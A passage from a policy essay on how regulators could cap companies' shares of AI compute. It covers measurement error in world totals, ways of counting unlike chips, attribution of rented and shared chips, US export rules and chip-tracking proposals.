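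Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds little public data on which hardware trained which models, even among open-source ones. A government could make developers report their runs in confidence, but announcing a threshold based on the largest run would reveal that run's size. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and the regulator sets it at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, everyone knows that somebody has completed a run of 8 × 10^26. A ratio cap reveals the next-largest holder's amount in the same way, while a share cap reveals only the world total.

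### Errors in the world total

Suppose a company has 5 units of compute, the regulator estimates the world total at 100, and the law caps each company's share at 5%. The company's estimated share is exactly at the limit, but if the true total could be anywhere between 80 and 125, its actual share could be anywhere between 4% (5/125) and 6.25% (5/80). The company would have to cut its holdings to 4 units to be certain of complying, and the regulator could be certain of a breach only above 6.25 units. Between those amounts, better records of the company's own chips wouldn't show whether it is breaking the law, because that also depends on how many chips others have, which they may want to keep secret.

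The regulator has to decide whether uncertainty about a company's share should count for or against the company. If the penalty for exceeding 5% is a forced sale, it seems fair to wait until a company has more than 6.25 units. If the only consequence is extra audits, the regulator could start them at 4 units, because an unnecessary audit does much less harm than an unnecessary forced sale.

A company's share of compute can realistically differ by more than a percentage point depending on whether the total includes all chips sold or only those running. At the end of 2025, a company with a million H100-equivalents had 5% of the 20 million sold, but 6.25% of the total if only 16 million were running, as in Epoch AI's reference scenario.

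Counting chips sold would be easier, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and their sales records would give a regulator most of the total. Smuggling wouldn't affect this total, since a smuggled chip has still been sold. Chinese chipmakers might not report their sales, but the effect would be fairly small. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies, 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to other owners. If the true Chinese figure were twice as high, the world total would rise by 5.5%, and a 5% share would fall to 4.7%.

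The drawback of counting chips sold is that the total never falls. If a bust made rivals shut down most of their chips, the surviving company's measured share would not change, and the cap would fail to prevent the concentration it was meant to prevent.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate relative amounts better than absolute ones, because errors in the estimates for different companies may be linked, as Epoch AI warns about its own. Suppose an outsider knows that Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, and that one company bought 20% of them and another 15%. The first company has between 1.6 and 2.4 million and the second between 1.2 and 1.8 million. The outsider can't tell whether the first exceeds a ceiling of two million, but can tell that it has a third more than the second. A regulator that can demand each company's records can also tell whether the first exceeds the ceiling.

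### Adding unlike chips

A regulator also needs a way to add different chips together, and the choice of method can change a company's share a lot. In this invented example, company A has a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and company B has a million of the Nvidia Blackwell chips used in GB200 servers. The operations and power figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the memory figures come from the makers' specifications.

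| What the law counts | A's share of the two companies' total | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Power used by the equipment | 29% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Speed of reading from memory | 27% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 21% | 3.9 to 1 |

A ratio cap of three would restrict B only if the law counted operations.

A chip's capacity in H100 equivalents depends on the precision of the operations counted. The H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at either precision counts as half an H100 at 16 bits but a quarter at 8 bits. Epoch AI used 16-bit operations in an earlier estimate of companies' computing capacity and now uses 8-bit operations.

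The best measure depends on what the chips are for. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* mostly uses total processing performance, but switches to memory speed to estimate how many AI research agents could run. Memory speed is an incomplete measure too. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some chips, such as Groq's, build their memory into the processor, so the usual figure for the speed of separate memory chips doesn't apply to them.

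Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert one chip into another. For a cap that compares companies, a single official list would be better, because two companies with the same chips would then get the same total. But revising the list could immediately put a company in breach, even if it hadn't bought anything. If the regulator in the example switched from measuring operations to measuring power, A's share would rise from 21% to 29%.

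How real companies compare also depends on the measure. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68% as much compute as OpenAI by the median estimates, and 74% as much power. But it spent 42% as much on cloud computing that year, which may be because it grew mostly late in the year or paid less for its chips. If OpenAI were limited to twice Anthropic's level, it would comply by compute and power but not by spending. Epoch AI allows for a larger error in Anthropic's power figure because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a company's account of its rival.

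### Assigning chips to one holder

No matter how a law divides chips between owners and users, each chip should appear only once on each list. Otherwise the shares add up to more than 100%. Microsoft, for instance, uses its own compute to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, but says it could be up to about 25% as large as the compute OpenAI uses directly. Including it could raise OpenAI's total from 1.74 million to 2.18 million H100-equivalents and put the company over a ceiling of two million. Epoch AI counts similar compute as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it. A law would need one test for both cases, such as which company can switch the chips to other work.

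A regulator also needs a rule for attributing chips in shared data centres to tenants. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an existing US export control that applies when a company from a restricted country remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's capacity. If a compute cap used that test, a tenant using 60% of a 10,000-chip data centre would count as holding all 10,000 chips, while a tenant using 45% of another data centre the same size would count as holding none. Counting in proportion to use would attribute 6,000 chips to the first tenant and 4,500 to the second, which is fairer but requires good records of each tenant's use.

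A long lease makes renting chips similar to owning them. An owner who rents chips out by the month can refuse to renew almost at once, but under a five-year lease it may have no right to take them back until the lease ends. A law against dependence on chip owners could therefore treat a long-term renter as the owner until the lease is close to its end.

A new US rule shows how officials can attribute rented compute to the company that uses it. Since November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company based in China or another restricted country. That is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together. It also covers access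 through intermediaries and by foreign subsidiaries of companies based in restricted countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework.

This is a big change because the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its rules didn't cover computing capacity sold as a service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The new threshold is fixed, so a data centre can check it from its own customer records without estimating the world total.

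### Which checks work today

Officials already collect some of the information they would need. Under the new US rule, suppliers are expected to keep records of the checks foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns those customers. For five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, exporters must also send monthly reports on chips supplied to American companies. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These requirements could provide much of the data for a registry, but they cover only some companies and countries.

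The United States also tested reporting in 2024, when the Bureau ran a pilot survey of AI developers and computing clusters and called the information "vital" (FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*). According to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), the Bureau then proposed making companies file quarterly reports under President Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became a final rule. The pilot suggests that companies can fill in such reports, but it doesn't show how accurate their answers would be.

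A worldwide registry is still only a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining one with records of each chip's path from factory to buyer, but they admit that some of their other mechanisms, especially hardware changes, aren't ready. Epoch AI's public data on large sites cover only 15% of the world's AI chips, though a government with legal powers could find many more.

Researchers have studied location checks more closely. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a comparison of five methods. Only two were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough: physical inspection, and timing a signal between the chip and a trusted server to estimate how far apart they are. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar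 than signals did. The simulations can't show how well the signals would work in thousands of real data centres.

The chip industry's trade association called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports it, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him it was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it will require smaller cloud customers outside the United States to use its tracking software. A bill to require tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips was close to passing in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

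Even perfect location data wouldn't show who was using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. So location checks help most with limits on countries, and a regulator enforcing limits on users would also need the cloud companies' records.

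A regulator would need the most detailed data to enforce a limit on research within each company. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would log every job's chip type, computing time and user for the auditor to check. They would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that they said didn't improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%.

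A fixed ceiling is much simpler to audit because the auditor only has to count the chips and identify who holds them, without deciding whether each experiment makes models more capable.

### Limits that move

Companies order chips and sign leases long before they use them, so they need to know what limit will apply. A fixed ceiling lets them know in advance. Regulators may change it, but they can give notice, whereas a rival's bankruptcy can put a company over a share cap without warning.

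A fixed limit is less predictable when companies share it. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that, under the AI Diffusion Framework, ordinary importers would have to race for what remained of their country's quota. Even a buyer that knew the exact quota couldn't be sure of getting any chips.

If a regulator turned a share cap into a yearly number of H100-equivalents, the number would soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents when the regulator announces a 5% cap, each company may have one million. If the total triples within a year, one million is only 1.7% of it. Updating the number every quarter would keep the limit at about 3.8% of the total or higher, but would give companies less time to plan.

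Averaging a company's share over time can keep a short disruption from pushing it over a relative cap. Suppose a company has 5 of the world's 100 units, the cap is 5.5%, and a rival's collapse cuts the total to 80. The company's share immediately rises to 6.25%. If the law uses the average share over the past 12 months, the company doesn't exceed the cap for almost five months. If the total recovers after three months, the average never rises above about 5.3%. But averaging also gives customers less protection in the months when they have the fewest alternatives.

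The law could also include a safe harbour, which would protect a company from penalties if it stayed within the latest published number. It shouldn't be punished because the regulator's estimate was wrong. A harder case is a company whose share rises only because others have shrunk. Full protection would let the firm in the opening case keep half of the world's compute indefinitely. The law could instead stop it from adding chips, much as the 10% deposit cap stops only takeovers, and require it to serve customers on fair terms until its share fell.

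A company that must shrink needs time to find buyers. The new US export rule gives data centres 90 days to get a licence for existing arrangements. That may be enough for paperwork, but probably not for selling 400,000 chips in a bust. A longer deadline would give rivals time to recover and raise money to buy the chips, though customers would depend on the dominant firm until they were sold.
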